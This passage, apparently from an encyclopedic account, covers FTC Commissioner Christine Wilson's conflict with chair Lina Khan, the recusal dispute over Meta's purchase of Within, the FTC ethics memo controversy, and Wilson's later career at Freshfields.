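Wilson also complained that Khan had concentrated power in her own office and shut out the career staff, the lawyers and economists who stay at the FTC when chairs change. According to the Revolving Door Project, Wilson wrote in her resignation letter that Khan had "scorned and sidelined" them, and she cited a 2021 ban on staff speaking at outside events. The group attributed the ban to the merger workload.

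She had better evidence in the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which asks employees whether their senior leaders maintain high standards of honesty and integrity. The FTC's score on this question fell from 87 percent in 2020 to 53 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, then rose to 58 percent in 2023, after Wilson had left. Gordon and Murray (2024), in *The Federal Trade Commission and chair Lina Khan are plagued by classic*, took these figures from a report by the staff of the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee. They added that the score for how well leaders motivated staff had dropped from 80 percent to below 50, and that the FTC had gone from the highest-rated federal agency to one of the lowest.

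The report also quoted FTC managers who complained of micromanagement, needless delays and "scapegoating of career staff". Gordon and Murray suspected a political agenda behind the report, but noted that the agency's managers were far more likely to donate to Democrats than to Republicans. That makes the managers' complaints harder to dismiss as partisan.

The House Oversight Committee, also led by Republicans, published a similar report on October 31, 2024, five days before the presidential election. The committee accused Khan of driving out important employees and destroying the staff's confidence in her leadership. The law firm Epstein Becker Green said it was unclear whether any Democrats supported the report.

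The survey figures are much stronger evidence than either committee's conclusions. They leave little doubt that trust in the FTC's leaders collapsed, but they do not show why. Wilson believed that many employees shared Khan's goals but were uncomfortable with her "dishonesty and subterfuge". Employees may also have given their leaders lower ratings because a new chair changed the agency's direction quickly and relied less on their judgment. The question covered senior leaders in general, so the answers cannot show whether Khan was dishonest or only unpopular.

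### The Meta and Within case

Wilson's most specific charge was that Khan had prejudged the case over Meta's purchase of Within, a small company that made a virtual reality fitness app, and had refused to recuse herself.

The FTC can ask a federal judge to halt a merger, and it can also hold a trial before its own administrative law judge, whose decision the commissioners review on appeal. Commissioners who vote to bring an administrative case can therefore end up judging it. In the summer of 2022 the FTC took both routes against the Within deal, and Meta asked Khan to recuse herself.

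*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* describes what Khan had said about Facebook before joining the FTC. In 2017, as legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, Khan signed a letter urging the agency to stop Facebook from buying potential rivals and promising new products. In a 2018 interview, she said she hoped the FTC would "look at that very closely and block it" if Facebook announced another acquisition. In December 2020, she wrote on Twitter that the company was "following this playbook in the virtual reality space".

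Khan declined to step aside, which left the decision to the other three commissioners (Nylen and Birnbaum, 2023). In September 2022, Khan's office sent them a five-page explanation. Someone accidentally passed it to the FTC lawyers who were litigating against Meta, and Khan then described it as a draft. The other commissioners eventually gave Meta a copy so that both sides had the same information. On February 1, 2023, Slaughter and Bedoya voted to let Khan take part, and Wilson dissented.

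Wilson relied on three appeals court decisions from 1964 to 1970 about Paul Rand Dixon, an earlier FTC chair. In two, judges found that he should not have taken part because he had given speeches touching on pending cases. In the third, *American Cyanamid*, they objected to his earlier work for a Senate subcommittee that had investigated the same companies over the same conduct. Wilson argued that Khan's involvement went further than Dixon's because Khan had led a House investigation of large technology companies and co-written its 450-page report. The report mentioned Meta's purchases of virtual reality game studios, and the FTC's complaint about Within listed some of the same purchases.

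In the FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*, Slaughter and Bedoya replied that Dixon had investigated the conduct he later judged, whereas the Within deal did not exist when Khan worked for the House. The House subcommittee had studied eleven technology markets, but not virtual reality. They also argued that officials may hold strong views on law and policy, that Khan's expertise was an important reason for her nomination, and that Meta had completed other acquisitions without a challenge while she was chair. Wilson answered that there was no evidence that Khan had voted on those deals.

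The two sides also disagreed about Judge Boasberg's January 2022 ruling that Khan could vote to sue Facebook. The majority drew heavily on his reasoning. Wilson pointed out that he had treated Khan as a prosecutor, and that the law expects more neutrality from a judge.

None of the precedents fit exactly. Dixon gave his speeches as FTC chair while the cases were pending, and Khan made her remarks before she took office. But the newness of the Within deal did not help the majority much, because in 2018 Khan had wanted Facebook's next acquisition blocked before she knew what it would be. The majority's suggestion that Meta was "effectively, a different acquiring company" because Facebook had changed its name and focus was even weaker.

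The public could not see some of Wilson's other evidence, because the majority had blacked out passages of her dissent about advice from the agency's own ethics staff. *Republican regulator rips Lina Khan in ‘noisy exit’* (Bove, 2023) quotes her charge that the deletions had "no purpose but to protect Ms. Khan from embarrassment." The deletions did spare Khan, but the majority also had a genuine reason for them. It cited a 1984 policy that stops commissioners from quoting staff advice without majority consent, so that staff can speak frankly.

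In June 2023, eleven weeks after Wilson left, Bloomberg published the advice that Lorielle Pankey, the FTC's top ethics official, had given about Khan's role in the Meta case. Pankey wrote on August 31, 2022 that she had "strong reservations" about Khan acting as a judge in the case. Brown (2023), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Ignored Ethics Official's Advice About Meta Case*, quotes her recommendation that Khan recuse herself "to avoid an appearance of partiality concern." William Kovacic, a former Republican chair of the FTC, said that commissioners had always followed such advice and that ignoring it was "playing with fire".

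Other details favored Khan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023) reports that Pankey left the decision to her and concluded that taking part would not be an ethics violation. According to a Bloomberg passage reproduced by Hot Air (2023), a lawyer in the general counsel's office had also told Khan that there was no issue, because she had never commented on this particular deal. The memo therefore confirmed that official advice supported Wilson's call for recusal, but it did not support her stronger claim that Khan's participation would violate federal ethics standards.

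The memo also led Republicans in Congress to challenge Khan's testimony. At a hearing in April 2023, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers asked her whether she had ever failed to follow the ethics official's advice. Khan said "no", and added that her actions were consistent with the official's "legal statements". That June, the Republican chairs of the House Judiciary Committee and House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023) wrote to her about what they called misleading testimony. The Revolving Door Project, writing in The American Prospect, called her testimony accurate because Pankey had said that she could legally take part. That supports Khan's claim about the legal statements, but not her denial that she had ever failed to follow the official's advice.

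The Revolving Door Project had a better argument about Pankey, who owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Meta stock. In its *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023), the group asked the FTC's inspector general to investigate and complained that Pankey had written the memo at Wilson's request and had advised Khan only orally. MLex reported in *FTC defends ethics official who held Meta stocks amid controversy over Khan’s* that the agency defended her.

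Pankey should not have advised on who could judge Meta while she owned its stock, and her memo is less authoritative because she did. But Within was so small compared with Meta that the case could hardly have changed the value of her shares, and she based her reasoning on public statements that anyone can check.

A federal judge refused to block the purchase, Meta completed it in February 2023, and the FTC dropped its administrative complaint later that month, so Khan never had to rule on the case.

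### A Commission without Republicans

Businesses and some former FTC officials regretted Wilson's departure. Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called her a "voice of reason" and said the FTC badly needed oversight. Christopher Leach, a former FTC attorney, said Wilson had respected the staff's hard work even when she voted against the result. The Revolving Door Project, however, called her exit good news "for anyone who cares about effective antitrust enforcement."

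Wilson's resignation changed little about how the Commission voted, because the three Democrats already had a majority and the FTC can act with seats vacant. But it left nobody to publish a dissent. Leach, by then defending companies at the law firm Mayer Brown, said that dissents like Wilson's had guided courts and challengers to the "most vulnerable aspects of agency action." Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, predicted that new merger guidelines would probably be issued without a dissent, and the FTC approved them 3-0 in December 2023.

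By resigning in protest, Wilson gave up the Commission's only Republican vote and the right to publish dissents, both of which she could have used to oppose what she believed was lawbreaking by the FTC. Both Republican seats stayed empty until the spring of 2024, when Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak joined the Commission.

On the day Wilson announced her resignation, Joshua Wright, a former Republican commissioner, pointed out that the Supreme Court had distinguished the FTC from another agency partly because of the FTC's partisan balance. He said this balance was now "illusory".

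The Supreme Court has since taken away much of the FTC's independence. President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025, and in June 2026 the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may remove FTC commissioners. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners after Franklin Roosevelt tried to fire one. The same day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who criticized both rulings, found no consistent principle behind them.

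Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, defended its continuing role in antitrust, but Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* described the agency as now just as beholden to the White House as the Department of Justice is. A commissioner from the minority party can now dissent only as long as the president tolerates it.

### Freshfields

Between leaving the FTC and returning to a law firm, Wilson founded an organization that provides safe housing and support services to survivors of human trafficking and sexual exploitation. Freshfields, an international law firm, gave the organization free legal help, including with its incorporation.

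Freshfields announced on February 1, 2024 that Wilson had joined its Washington office as a senior adviser. The firm said that she would help executives and boards of directors with complex regulation and keep supporting the survivors' organization. She attributed her choice to her "twin passions" for antitrust law and for fighting trafficking, and to the firm's ability to advise clients across borders. She told Legal Business that she had wanted that kind of service as a client at Delta.

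Among her critics, Weissman had said that it would be interesting to see what she did next, and the Revolving Door Project had predicted that she would go back to defending corporations at a large firm. Freshfields' antitrust clients included United Airlines and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Commissioner Who Resigned in Protest Joins Freshfields* (2024). The firm was defending Alphabet against a Justice Department lawsuit that sought to break up its advertising technology business.

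The prediction was correct, but it was easy to make about a lawyer who had spent most of her career at such firms. Its accuracy is also weak evidence about her motives as a commissioner, because she had told the Senate in 2018 that existing antitrust laws were adequate for big technology companies, long before she quarreled with Khan or needed a new job.

When Wilson joined Freshfields, Jamillia Ferris led the firm's US antitrust, competition and trade practice. Wilson had taken over that job by May 5, 2025. Freshfields (2025) quoted her under the new title when it announced the hiring of antitrust partner Marin Boney. In 2026, Wilson's biography on the firm's website listed her as a partner and the leader of the practice, and included work involving state attorneys general among her specialties.

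In the announcement about Boney, Wilson said that antitrust and other regulation had lately become critical to private equity deals. Khan contributed to that change, so the kind of enforcement that Wilson resigned over also created work for the practice she now leads. In September 2023, for example, the FTC sued the private equity firm Welsh Carson over its purchases of anesthesia practices in Texas.
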